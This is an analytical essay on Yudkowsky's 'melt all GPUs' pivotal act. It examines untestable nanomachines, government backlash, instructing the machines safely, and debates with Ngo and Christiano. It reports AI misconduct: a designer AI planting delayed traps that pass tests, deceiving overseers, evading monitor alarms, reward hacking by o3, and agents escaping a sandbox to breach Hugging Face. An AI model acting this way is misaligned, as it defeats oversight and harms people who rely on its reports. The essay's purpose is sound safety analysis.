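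Secrecy would protect the team while it worked and deny the chips' owners a warning, but it would become much less valuable on the day of the strike. The team's own AGI runs on AI chips, and if the nanomachines destroyed those too, the team would lose the system it needs to update the rule. Sparing them would leave the team with the only large cluster still working on Earth, which would identify it as the attacker. The cluster would be hard to hide from the company that supplies its power, because it would use as much electricity as a city. An anonymous strike might also be worse than an open one, since governments that didn't know who was responsible would start by suspecting each other.

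### Why nobody could rehearse the strike

The team could test a good deal indoors by releasing machines in a sealed building full of chips and other electronics, seeing which devices failed, correcting the design and trying again. Even a small trial would reveal some rare faults. If about three trillion machines, weighing only three grams in total, ran without a fault, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than one machine in a trillion misfires.

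To show in the same way that the machines misjudge fewer than one device in a million, the team would have to test them on three million devices without an error. Making those devices as varied as the ones in the real world would be a much bigger problem than finding enough of them. Tests on new servers in a laboratory would reveal little about how the machines would judge a thirty-year-old hospital scanner in a humid basement. An indoor trial also wouldn't reproduce weather, a year's ultraviolet light or the dust of several thousand cities.

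An outdoor trial would come closer to real conditions, but if the machines can copy themselves, it would also release them into the wild, and the wind could carry them around the world. The team would have to rely on the limit on copying to end the trial, but that limit is one of the things it most needs to test. A realistic trial on somebody else's cluster would also alert others, which the simultaneous strike is meant to avoid.

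Some parts of the plan cannot be tested, such as how nine nuclear powers would behave just after all their AI chips fail. Yudkowsky's remark that an AI would not get a thousand failed attempts at burning the GPUs applies most strongly to these parts. The first full-scale test would be the act itself, so the team would have to predict from small trials how the nanomachines would behave in places where it had never tried them. A wrong prediction could harm people as well as damage the wrong machines.

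### The comparison with Stuxnet

The reader who worried about boastful technicians was commenting in 2022 on a LessWrong post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that criticised plans for pivotal acts. The reader's main claim was that such acts are limited by time and resources rather than intelligence. In the reader's own engineering work, thinking of a solution had taken less than 1% of the effort, and the rest went into building it, finding out why it failed and building it again. Even if an AGI could think of solutions instantly, most of the schedule could remain.

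The reader also argued that a pivotal act has to stop every adversary, and used Stuxnet to show how rarely sabotage achieves that. Stuxnet was a computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant before it was discovered in 2010. Its makers knew exactly which equipment they were attacking, and centrifuges are unusually easy to break because they spin so fast that a bad command can make them tear themselves apart. But the worm destroyed only about 10% of the plant's centrifuges, by the estimate the reader cited. A plan against all AI projects would face many kinds of equipment, owners who kept spares, and rivals the team might not know about.

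The comparison with Stuxnet works well against a single raid but less well against a standing ban. Stuxnet's makers lost most of their advantage when others found the worm, whereas the nanomachines would still be everywhere after the first day. If each pass destroyed a random 10% of the remaining chips, 22 passes would leave less than a tenth of them and 44 would leave less than a hundredth. But survival is rarely random, and a chip that escaped the first pass because it was in a sealed vault would still be there for the second. A 100% standard is right for projects that could build a dangerous AGI, but too strict for scattered chips.

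Another LessWrong reader complained that most of the comment was about hiding from one's own government, which is irrelevant if the team is a government or works for one. Such a team wouldn't have to worry about permits or suspicious police, but other states' intelligence services could still detect it, and its factory would still have to order parts and wait for them. A second reply suggested thinking of the machines as life, which builds complicated things from simple ingredients without a factory. The sceptic accepted that the rest would follow from the first self-replicating machine, but said that somebody still has to make that one. To show how long even a well-understood biological product takes, the sceptic cited Pfizer's aim of cutting the production time for a batch of its COVID-19 vaccine from 15 weeks to 8.

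### When governments find out

The reader who asked Yudkowsky in November 2021 about government backing was thinking of the hours after the strike, when the nearest authority might seize the team and its AGI. Yudkowsky had no realistic answer. He could picture a pact with Singapore, or Hassabis forming a team sealed off from the rest of his company. He also accepted that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes everything the team must do before and after it to keep the situation stable.

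The reader thanked him and asked him to say this more often, for example on Arbital, where the political side of a pivotal act had been easy to miss. The reader feared that alignment would be solved by a near miracle and the world would still be lost because nobody had worked on the politics. This complaint was reasonable, since if the political problem is easier than alignment, as Yudkowsky thought, that is a reason to expect progress from working on it and doesn't justify leaving it until last.

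The reader doubted that Singapore could resist larger states, and someone replied that threatening Singapore would look much less attractive if it had an ally able to "find and melt arbitrary objects". The reply uses Yudkowsky's point about the machines' wider power to explain how Singapore could be defended. Nobody would doubt that power after the strike.

As a deterrent, this has two weaknesses. The first is that the team proves its power only by striking, so the deterrent does not protect it during the months of preparation. The sceptic under Critch's post made the related argument that states do not usually bargain with people they regard as terrorists, and that anyone who threatens a state must first convince it that the threat is real and then survive a pre-emptive attack. The second weakness is that melting objects is a clumsy defence against people. Police can arrest a research team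 without any equipment worth destroying. To prevent this, the team would need its host government's support, or would have to instruct the machines to retaliate if the team were arrested, which few governments would tolerate on their territory.

In the 2022 discussion of *AGI ruin*, the same problem came up with Iceland in place of Singapore. The reader who had at first found the act too weak concluded that Iceland might have to escalate a conflict with all the major military powers and win it. A government might send special forces to kill the researchers, or fire missiles at the laboratory. Some of the researchers might also leave in disgust.

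The participant who had brought up Iceland replied that nanotechnology would offer many kinds of defence. In an extreme case, the team could use its AGI to build a rocket and a Moon base with more than ten years of supplies, then move there with the AGI before melting the GPUs. The participant called this probably excessive, but offered it as proof that the problem of retaliation has at least one solution that does not require solving all of alignment first. Building the base would add a large and very visible engineering project to a plan already short of time.

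The participant also thought it plausible that the entire world would give in for ten years or so after an overwhelming display of force. The participant said that world powers have sometimes been surprisingly reluctant to risk direct conflict, but admitted that a plan without this assumption would be much better. The years after 1945 give the idea some support, since the Soviet Union did not attack the United States while only the Americans had nuclear weapons. But it did not give in either, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. A working ban on AI chips would block the equivalent response. Unlike the American bomb, it would also take something away from every major power at once.

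A reader in another LessWrong discussion expected the opposite, that a full-scale military confrontation over control of the AGI would be almost inevitable if it remained available after the strike to carry out further destruction for a small group. This prediction is plausible because governments would have just learned that one AI system can deprive the rest of the world of a technology overnight. They would have reason to take enormous risks to capture it, or to destroy it if capture seemed impossible. The team would be safest if the machines could enforce the ban without the AGI, but then nobody could correct the machines.

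## Why instructing the machines safely would be hard

Yudkowsky rejects melting the GPUs as a plan because the machines would have to work in the open world. In a comment from November 2021, he wrote that the AI would have to produce nanomachines that could travel over the Earth's surface, avoid bacteria, find the GPU farms and melt them without harming people or damaging vital infrastructure. He called this a huge alignment problem, bigger than that of the easiest pivotal act he knew of. Machines in a sealed laboratory would meet only what the staff had put there, but outdoors they would meet pacemakers, aircraft, power stations and many other things that nobody on the team had thought about.

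In his 2022 list, however, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that did its job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that low standard, a few thousand wrecked hospital machines would not be a failure of alignment. The details probably matter to him because an AI that has to get them right needs broad knowledge of the world and a lot of freedom to act in it, which makes a much larger disaster harder to rule out.

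### The designer and its machines

One reader of the transcript asked why instructing the machines safely would be so much harder than making self-driving cars. The reader suggested training the machines to recognise GPUs, having them move by simple rules, limiting what they could use to copy themselves, and perhaps steering them by remote control. Someone replied that the team would have to align the AI that builds the machines, not the machines themselves.

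Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. A loyal AI might still design faulty machines, and a disloyal one might deliberately design machines that serve its own purposes, for example by passing every test and attacking people a year later. Testing is a good way to find accidental faults, but it is much less useful against a deliberate trap, because the designer would have planned for the tests.

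Another commenter was more worried that people would ask for the wrong thing and get it. The team might request machines that disable AI chips without considering what billions of dead machines would do to people's lungs. People could then be harmed even if the AI obeyed and the machines worked as requested.

The comparison with cars is fair for the machines but not for the AI. Developers of self-driving cars can put a human behind the wheel, drive millions of kilometres and correct the software after each mistake. A crash harms a few people, and everyone else can still learn from it. A car also cannot influence the engineers who decide whether it is safe.

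### "Destroy GPUs and harm no one"

Suppose the team tells its AGI to melt all GPUs with nanomachines. Many hospital scanners contain a GPU that turns raw measurements into pictures. Destroying it would not injure the patient directly, but a doctor might then be unable to tell whether a stroke came from a blocked artery or a bleeding one, and the treatment for a blocked artery can kill a patient who is bleeding. The machines could wait until the scanner was idle, but the next patient would have the same problem. If they spared everything in hospitals, somebody would put an AI cluster in a hospital basement. To choose well, the AI would have to know what scanners are for, how far away the next one is and what the owners of AI clusters are likely to try.

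Timing matters when a GPU is in a car. Many newer cars use one to interpret camera images, and some rely on it to steer and brake. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 30 metres in the first second after the chip fails. Waiting until the car stops would not always be safe, because cars also stop at traffic lights and on level crossings. Even a car parked at home may be the only way to get someone to hospital that night.

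A server in a data center is a legitimate target, but disabling it could start a fire. Damaged chips can cause short circuits, and data centers often contain large backup batteries. If the world's 20 million AI chips were in servers of eight, there would be 2.5 million servers. If one in 10,000 caught fire, 250 fires would start at about the same time, some in buildings with staff inside. Cutting a few wires inside each chip would be safer than heating it, but somebody would have to think of this and check it on every type of server.

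What the AI should do in each case depends on the meaning of "harm". If the word covers only direct injury, the machines are allowed to disable the scanner. If it covers every death that would not otherwise have happened, the AI can't act at all, because removing the world's AI chips is certain to change who lives and who dies. If it also covers deaths that the AI fails to prevent, the AI has a reason to take charge of roads and hospitals as well. The team would have to either write down how much harm it accepts, and of what kinds, or trust the AI's judgement.

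The other half of the instruction is dangerous too. A LessWrong reader pointed out that people can always build more GPUs, so a superintelligent AI whose only goal was to minimize the number of GPUs would do best by wiping out all intelligent life. "Harm no one" is supposed to forbid that, but it might still permit the AI to keep every chip engineer asleep if the AI's definition of harm didn't cover that.

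The Arbital article *Identify goal concept* isolates one part of the difficulty, which is telling an AI that "strawberry" means a real strawberry and not a plastic one that looks the same to a webcam. It leaves aside the larger problems of finding a safe plan and identifying every harmful effect. Perfect recognition would prevent the mistakes that come from misjudging one device in a million, but it would not help with the scanner, the car or the server, because in those cases the machines have recognised the GPU correctly.

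Yudkowsky's longer versions of the example avoid some of these problems. Machines that targeted only GPU farms and clusters would spare most cars and scanners, and a short list of permitted methods could exclude heating. Most of the remaining cases would involve other work that large clusters do, such as storing hospital records or directing ambulances. Listing all of these cases would still be hard, but the list would be much shorter than the one needed for "all GPUs".

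### The strawberry problem

Yudkowsky's second example needs similar technology, but the AI doesn't have to act in the open world. It must put two strawberries that are identical down to the cells, but not necessarily the molecules, on a plate and then do nothing else. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry this exactly, so the AI would have to invent tools that work on single cells, probably including some kind of nanotechnology.

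The copying part of the task requires a very capable AI. If the AI makes strawberries and not something else, its operators can evidently direct it. If it then stops, it stays within limits on what it does, even though a capable AI could find many reasons to continue, such as guarding the strawberries or checking them again.

| | Copying a strawberry | Melting the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Control over individual cells | Machines that copy themselves outdoors |
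| Place | One laboratory | The whole Earth |
| Opponents | None | Governments and the chips' owners |
| Checking the result | Compare two strawberries under a microscope | Search the world for hidden clusters |
| End of the task | When the strawberries are on the plate | When somebody lifts the ban |

The two tasks need roughly the same technical power, so comparing them isolates the difficulty that comes from the surroundings. A team that failed at the strawberry task would have failed to direct a very capable AI, or to make it stop, because hospitals, traffic and hostile governments play no part in that task. Even if it succeeded, the team would still have to deal with everything in the right-hand column.

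Some readers find the strawberry task confusing. The AI has to get its atoms from somewhere, so it cannot literally do nothing else, and nobody has said exactly how much it may change. Another reader objected that an aligned AI might fail the task because it cared about people and would not want to stand by while some 155,000 of them die each day. This reader suspected that the strawberry problem might be harder than aligning an AI for a pivotal act, and thought it would be more useful to study how to make an AI that cares about dogs, since some people care about dogs and so such minds are possible.

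This is a good objection to using the strawberries as a minimum standard for alignment. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between the two tasks, because Yudkowsky restricts both in the same way. The "(only)" in his 2021 wording amounts to "and do nothing else" on the scale of a planet.

### Learning without cheap failures

Engineers normally make a new technology safe by watching it fail and correcting it. Yudkowsky argues that this method stops working at what he calls the first critical try, the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if it were unaligned. One of his examples is an AI that is smart enough to build a nanosystem and is allowed to. In the GPU-melting scenario, the critical try therefore comes when the team first asks a sufficiently capable AI for a design and builds what it suggests, long before the strike, which nobody can rehearse.

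He expects people could solve alignment in a hundred years if they could retry after every disaster. As an example, he notes that most neural networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid for decades before researchers adopted a much simpler one that worked better. (The simpler function leaves positive numbers unchanged and returns zero for all others.) He fears the first serious attempt at alignment will depend on ideas like the sigmoid, which seem clever and work on weak systems but break on strong ones.

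Researchers disagree about how much the team could learn by practising on weaker AIs first, largely because they disagree about whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. Yudkowsky argues that some faults appear only in stronger AIs. An AI too weak to get away with deceiving its operators has no reason to try, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do once it was stronger. Other researchers expect AI to improve gradually, with many small disasters that reveal the same faults while people can still fix them.

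### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo and Yudkowsky also argued about whether developers can confine a skill to its approved use. Yudkowsky imagined training an AI to drive red cars. Everything it learns about steering and braking also applies to blue cars, so it will be able to drive those too, and the developers can at best get it to refuse. Similarly, an AI that can design a machine to survive outdoors, find a chip and disable it already knows much of what it would need to design a machine that attacks people. Its operators would have to rely on its goals to keep it from doing so.

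As evidence, Yudkowsky cited the human brain, which has regions for vision and coordinating movement but none for designing cars, although people design them. He also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many fields, but GPT-3 picked up a wide range of abilities from text alone, with a simpler design than even Yudkowsky had predicted.

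Ngo replied that people also make the opposite mistake, grouping abilities together because they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky conceded that somebody who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any mind able to see could also hear. His car example strongly favours his argument because a car's colour makes no difference to driving. Designing nanomachines and manipulating people have less in common than driving two cars, and nobody has measured how much less.

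Ngo suggested that an AI might have a dangerous ability only to a small degree. For instance, it might do excellent science for a few hours but lose track of its aims after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember them. Yudkowsky answered that asking the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine is not much easier than asking for a hundred million, because most of the difficulty is in being able to make any at all. He thought it sensible to limit how far back an AI can look, but he recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000.

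The red-car argument applies more to the AI than to the nanomachines it builds. A nanomachine doesn't need general skills, and could be made to attach only to the metal layers of certain chips. A general AI can design such specialised machines, but the team would have to be sure that it had done so.

### Testing, limits on copying and restricted knowledge

The reader who had compared the task to self-driving cars accepted that the AI itself needed aligning, but proposed that people could check its designs in simulations and sealed rooms, even if they could never have invented them. Another commenter would reject any design that looked dangerous or was too hard to understand. A third pointed out that biotechnology already has such checks, since an order for DNA from certain bacteria would set off alarms.

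Yudkowsky argues in his 2022 list that people could not check any plan powerful enough to be a pivotal act. The AI would be useful because it knew things they did not, so they could not work out all the consequences of its plan. As a general rule this is too pessimistic, since a mathematician can often check a proof they could not have found. But people checking the nanomachines would have to show that the machines do nothing terrible anywhere, which is much harder than showing that they melt a chip. If people rejected every design they did not fully understand, they might reject all the designs that would work.

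Limiting the machines' ability to copy themselves would reduce the damage from many mistakes, especially if they needed an ingredient that only the team could supply. Even a disloyal AI could not easily overcome a shortage of a chemical element. But the team would then need a factory to maintain the ban.

The reader also wanted to restrict the AI's knowledge to little more than physics and chemistry, so that it could not understand the world well enough to take over. Yudkowsky similarly told Ngo that the first workable form of alignment would consist almost entirely of getting the AI not to think about dangerous subjects it didn't need. The possible exemption for biology in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* follows the same idea, applying only to AIs that had not learned from internet text and had not reached the level where they start talking or planning.

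Designing nanomachines takes more than textbook chemistry, though. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that does science is more dangerous than one that proves theorems, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to decide between them. Planning experiments involves choosing actions for their effects, which is the ability the team would like its AI to lack. He thought an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be safer, but he knew of no pivotal act that required only that kind of analysis.

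With the GPU melters, restricting the AI's knowledge also conflicts with the instruction. An AI that knows only physics and chemistry doesn't know what a hospital is, so it cannot take care to spare the patients. The team could write the targeting rules itself and have the AI design the machines, but then people would have to foresee the scanner, the car and the fire. This conflict hardly arises with the strawberries. It seems the most convincing argument for Yudkowsky's view that the act is needlessly difficult to align, because in the open world the team must either give up one of its better safeguards or do the hardest part by hand.

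### Whether nanotechnology is safer to think about than minds

Yudkowsky prefers an AI that designs nanosystems to one that writes AI code or models human psychology, but this preference depends on keeping these subjects apart. In a LessWrong comment, he described an AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and one application of it. If it began to reason about human or artificial minds, an alarm would go off and the team would abandon that line of research. He wrote that just interrupting each such thought and carrying on would be fatal once the twentieth escaped detection. An alarm that caught 95% of these thoughts, for example, would have only a 36% chance of catching twenty in a row.

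The ranking is reasonable because an AI that understands people could persuade its operators to do what it wants, and one that understands AI could make itself more capable. An AI that knows only about molecules can do harm mainly through the objects it designs. People have to build those objects, so they have a chance to check the designs first.

But a reader asked how Yudkowsky knew that the technology for a pivotal act could be designed without thinking about minds. The answer in the thread was that nanotechnology is physically possible, which doesn't address the question. The reader's doubt is justified for the GPU melters, because the ban has to work against people who hide chips, disguise them and try to arrest the team, and somebody has to think about what those people will do. Yudkowsky's preferred act may avoid this problem, but he hasn't named it. Developers would also have to change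 how they build AI, because the leading models of 2026 learn from huge amounts of text about people and are especially good at writing code.

### How AI systems behaved in 2025 and 2026

Current AI systems interpret instructions far better than GPT-3 did. A leading 2026 chatbot can explain why the scanner is a problem for the instruction "destroy GPUs and harm no one" and suggest cases the team has missed. People would therefore not have to write all of the long list of details themselves.

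However, an AI can understand what people want and do something else. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program but instead looked up the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. When METR asked models about this kind of cheating, they acknowledged that the user did not want it.

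Agents have also gone beyond their authorised tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. One commenter pointed out that this must have taken two break-ins, one to reach the open internet and another to get from there to Hugging Face's internal data. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse to attack outside systems, so some commenters consider the incident weak evidence about alignment. That is a fair objection with regard to the hacking, but the agents were not supposed to have internet access at all.

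Both cases come from tests, and in the second OpenAI had removed some protections, so they do not show how often AI systems overstep their limits in ordinary use. They support Yudkowsky's view that an AI will not respect limits just because it understands them. They also support his opponents on learning from failure, since people noticed what had gone wrong and survived it. But none of these systems can design a self-replicating nanomachine, so even if training made such oversteps very rare, the team would still have to guess whether an AGI that could design the GPU melters would behave equally well. The team would be relying on that guess when it built the first machine.

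## What the example says about the minimum power needed

A team would have no reason to build an AI that could design the GPU melters if a weaker and safer AI could protect the world. Yudkowsky argues that none could. The steps of his argument appear in different parts of his conversation with Ngo and his 2022 list, but they fit together like this:

1. Other projects will build AGI within about three months to two years of the first one.
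2. Any of them could destroy the world with it.
3. So somebody has to stop all of them.
4. People cannot do this without an AI's help, or they could do it now.
5. So it takes an AI that can find plans people cannot find.
6. Such an AI is not passively safe, meaning that its operators cannot count on it being too weak to do great harm.

He concludes that an alignment method is good enough only if it works on an AI that powerful. The example of melting the GPUs gives readers a rough idea of how much power he means, but it is not a premise of his argument.

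Two of the steps follow less directly than the word "so" suggests. Premise 3 moves from what each project could do to a need to stop all of them, but other AIs might be able to contain a careless project. Premise 5 depends on the assumption that people fail for lack of ideas. They might instead fail because they are too few or too slow, in which case an AI with ordinary ideas and an enormous capacity for work might be enough.

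### An upper limit without a lower one

Suppose researchers could score the power of any AI from 0 to 100. Write P(a) for the score an AI needs to carry out act a, and M for the lowest such score among all the acts that would be enough. If melting the GPUs would be enough, then

M ≤ P(melting the GPUs)

If the GPU melter needs a score of 70, then M, the minimum power needed, is at most 70, and it is lower if some easier act would also work. The example is an overestimate in the sense that it gives an upper limit on M.

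The upper limit holds only for a version of the act that would work. A single raid would not, because the fabs could equip a new frontier training run within months. The score of 70 therefore has to cover the standing ban, including new targeting rules for disguised chips and a way to survive governments' reaction. Each of these raises the score, so the upper limit is higher than the phrase "melt all GPUs" suggests.

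The example sets no lower limit on M, because showing that one act would be enough doesn't rule out a weaker act that would also be enough. A lower limit has to come from premise 4, which puts M above whatever people can do unaided (say, 20), and from the failure to find any weaker act that would be enough. The range from 20 to 70 is wide, and by calling his overestimate "mild", Yudkowsky claims that M is near the top of it.

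| Act, in rough order of power | Who or what could do it | Would it stop every project? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish warnings about AI | People | No |
| Post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter | GPT-4 | No, according to Yudkowsky |
| Find cures for many diseases | A stronger AI | No |
| The act Yudkowsky prefers but has not named | An AGI slightly weaker than the GPU melter | Yes, according to Yudkowsky |
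| Melt all GPUs and prevent new clusters | An AGI that can design self-replicating machines | Yes, if the ban holds |
| Rebuild the solar system in a few days | A superintelligence | Yes, with a great deal of power to spare |

The last row also gives an upper limit, but it is too far above anything the task could need to be useful. The first three rows don't give a lower limit, because each "no" rules out only one act and leaves open what else an AI of the same power could do. An AI that could cure many diseases might also be able to do something different that stopped the other projects. To put M above that level, somebody would have to show that nothing such an AI could do would be enough, including things nobody has thought of yet.

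How much the failed search proves therefore depends on how good it was. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a much weaker act exists. If the search so far had a 60% chance of finding such an act, its failure should lower that estimate to about 29%. If it had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. Yudkowsky writes that people have looked hard, but outsiders can't judge this well, because he doesn't disclose his own preferred act and anyone who thought of something similar would have the same reasons for silence. People have publicly proposed several weaker acts but disagree about whether any would work.

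Measuring power on a single scale is also a simplification. One AI might be excellent at chemistry and another at breaking into computers. If one act needs mostly chemistry and another mostly hacking, neither needs more power overall, and there may be several least demanding acts, each relying on a different kind of ability. Yudkowsky can accept this as long as every such act needs a dangerous AI. But then the kind of ability matters at least as much as the amount, as he implied when he ranked work on nanosystems as less dangerous than work on minds.

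### The test applied to a modest proposal

Yudkowsky's test for a proposal is whether it could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. This test can be applied to a method that developers already use on chatbots, in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the AI more likely to give the kind they prefer.

A chatbot that answers everyday questions could not shut down the world's GPUs, so the developers would first have to make it far more capable. The raters would then have to compare two nanomachine designs without being able to tell which was safe. They would choose the one that looked safer, and the AI would learn to produce designs that look safe. They could not test the designs by building both, because a bad one might kill them. In his list, Yudkowsky makes the general point that nobody can train an AI by running lethal plans and penalizing the ones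 that killed the operators. The developers would have to train it on harmless questions and hope that its good behaviour carried over to the dangerous task. The method gives them no reason to expect this, so the proposal fails.

A supporter might answer that the raters could judge the design in small pieces. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) expects the first very powerful AI systems to work in roughly this way. He thinks developers will train AIs on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects, at first alongside many people. Raters could probably judge whether a joint would hold or whether a calculation contained an error. But the problem with the hospital scanner arises only when complete machines operate in the outside world, so raters who judged only the parts would not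 see it.

The failure shows that ratings alone would not be enough to align an AI this powerful. They might still work combined with other methods, or align a weaker AI that helps researchers find a better method.

Christiano also makes a more general complaint: Yudkowsky often finds a fault in one version of a research project, but to show that the whole project is hopeless he would have to consider every version that later researchers might choose. Yudkowsky allows that a hostile AI may find a route nobody foresaw, and Christiano thinks he should be more willing to allow the same for people. This seems right, and it suggests that the test is better for exposing false claims to a complete solution than for deciding which research is worth doing.

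### How closely others follow the leader

Premise 1, that other projects will soon catch up, is the easiest to compare with data. Yudkowsky told Ngo that three months to two years was the best case. In his list he wrote that two years after the leader can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He also said the GPU melter was meant to stop somebody else from destroying the world "in six months or three years".

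The best public evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests of ability to compare them with closed models, which people can use only through the developer.

| Comparison | How far open models trail closed ones |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, October 2025 | 3 months on average, or about 7 points |
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
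| Epoch AI's furniture test, 2026 | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 on another index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |

Epoch AI compares the 7-point gap of 2025 to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Its 2026 update compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the furniture test, in which models must reason about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

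All four results fall within Yudkowsky's range, mostly near its short end. But they measure how long ago a closed model had the same score, while premise 1 is about how long followers will take to match the current leader. Figures in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) show the difference. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had 60. Followers could take much longer than 3.4 months to reach 60 if the leader had just made an unusually large advance.

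Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private tests. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's average, the lag would be nearly eight months. The same analysis mentions that tests could also overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

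Secrecy would probably lengthen the leader's advantage. Developers often test a model for some time before releasing it, so public scores lag behind the best existing model. Followers can also copy part of a leader's work by training on its model's answers, which a company could prevent by keeping its AGI to itself. Meanwhile, it could use the AGI to speed up its own research. But a thief who copied the AGI's files could eliminate the lead in a day.

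The computing power of the five leading developers differed by less than a factor of three at the end of 2025, so rivals have the chips to follow the leader quickly. Several could probably repeat its work once they knew how.

Premise 1 is therefore plausible if AGI comes from extending methods that everyone uses, but less certain if it depends on a discovery that one company keeps secret. Yudkowsky leaned towards the second possibility in 2021, when he told Ngo that just making systems like GPT-3 larger would probably not be the first path to AGI. If the lead were four months, the team would have time for only about eight two-week rounds of designing and testing its nanomachines.

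### A late AGI in a world full of other AIs

Premise 2 assumes that a project that reaches AGI second, or tenth, could still destroy the world. Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky's stories describe what would happen if somebody received an extraordinarily powerful AI by magic. He argues that weaker AIs would come first, and that by the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, others would already have killed people in more boring ways or transformed research and development. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and this training would weed out any system that held back.

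If aligned AIs already did the profitable work and had repaired the software, an unaligned AGI switched on in such a world would have much less opportunity to earn money or to break into badly protected computers and run more copies of itself. Christiano calls this consuming the "free energy". The danger from the new AGI would depend on its strength relative to the AIs already at work, which would have been improving for longer.

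The objection is strong, but it holds only if there is enough time between useful AI and overwhelming AI for the defences to spread. Christiano concedes that this time may be short. He expects the world to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, and sees a real chance that this takes only months. He also agrees that if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping control.

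Defenders would also depend on slow institutions. An aligned AI could design a vaccine in a day, but people might still wait months for it. Yudkowsky expects an AI would have to kill a lot of people very quickly before the US drug regulator even considered approving vaccines faster. Because the defenders have to protect everybody, an attacker needs only one weakness that they have not yet fixed.

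The existing AIs would have to be aligned, too. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong reader hoped that AIs with many different goals would be safe because they would not agree to destroy humanity. Someone replied that they would not need to agree, because most goals would lead a capable enough AI to destroy humanity anyway. Unaligned AIs might well get in one another's way, but people could not rely on that to keep them safe.

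In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc compared both men's arguments with what had happened since 2022 and found Christiano's more impressive. AI had improved gradually from one model to the next, and programmers were using it much as he had described. A commenter thought that lc exaggerated the difference between the two records, but had also heard from Christiano a few days earlier that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow transition. Christiano defines this as the world economy doubling within four years before it first doubles within one.

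Another of lc's commenters argued that steady gains in ability can still bring sudden danger. If a score starts at −50 and rises by one point a month, and danger is zero while the score is negative and equal to the score afterwards, every new model looks as harmless as the last for fifty months. Then the danger starts to rise, although the models are improving no faster than before. In the commenter's example, a company tests one model and finds it probably safe, but a slightly better successor deceives its testers and escapes. Gradual progress up to 2026 is as consistent with this view as with Christiano's. The evidence would favour Christiano more clearly if AIs had started to cause serious but limited harm and people had learned to prevent it.

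### Lowering the risk without stopping everyone

Christiano rejects premise 3 and the whole idea of a pivotal act. He thinks that aligned AIs can reduce the danger in many ways at once, none of which would have to be decisive. For example, they could improve alignment research and demonstrate the risk so clearly that people act on it.

If ten projects each run an independent 10% risk of disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is 35%, as before. If better alignment methods cut each project's risk to 1%, that chance would rise to 90% without anyone having to stop a project. But if the number of projects then grew to a hundred, it would fall to 37%. Safer methods therefore protect the world permanently only if the risk per project keeps falling or the number of dangerous projects stops growing. A defender of premise 3 can say that somebody still has to make one of these happen.

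One commenter in the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* expected market forces to do part of this. As AIs become more powerful, developers may want alignment for selfish reasons, because an aligned system performs better and the tools for aligning it also help build competitive products. The commenter did not claim that this would be enough. Christiano casts doubt on it by arguing that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late.

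The commenter also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years, to show how rarely one event decides everything. The reply was that AGI is new and has its own causes and effects, so a lack of precedents proves little. Precedents are weak evidence for both sides here, since history also contains no example of a single act removing a danger like this.

A more useful criticism from the same discussion builds on the complaint that the term "pivotal act" splits a continuous range of actions in two. People then call an AI strong if it can perform a pivotal act and weak if it can't, and dismiss any safety tool that works only on weak AIs. At each step they overlook the cases in between. An AI that speeds up alignment research fivefold counts as weak, although it might change the prospects of everything after it.

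### More work or better ideas

Under premise 5, if people cannot stop the other projects, they need an AI that can find plans they cannot. Christiano thinks AIs may instead have about the same range of knowledge as people, or a weaker understanding, and make up for it by being fast and cheap. They could then transform the world well before they understood most of it better than people do.

In 2026, AI systems often helped in this way. lc, who does computer security research, reports that AIs were much better at it. They could read all of a program's source code and try dozens of unusual inputs overnight. Yet lc could understand nearly everything they did. They achieved more mainly because they never got tired or bored and anyone could run as many copies as they liked.

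The same advantage could matter a lot to a team with a short lead. Ten thousand copies of an AI no more inventive than a good chemist, each working ten times as fast, would do 100,000 chemist-years of thinking in a year. Humanity could in principle supply that many chemists, but not to one project within a few months. A task can therefore be impossible for people to finish in time even if they could come up with every idea it needs.

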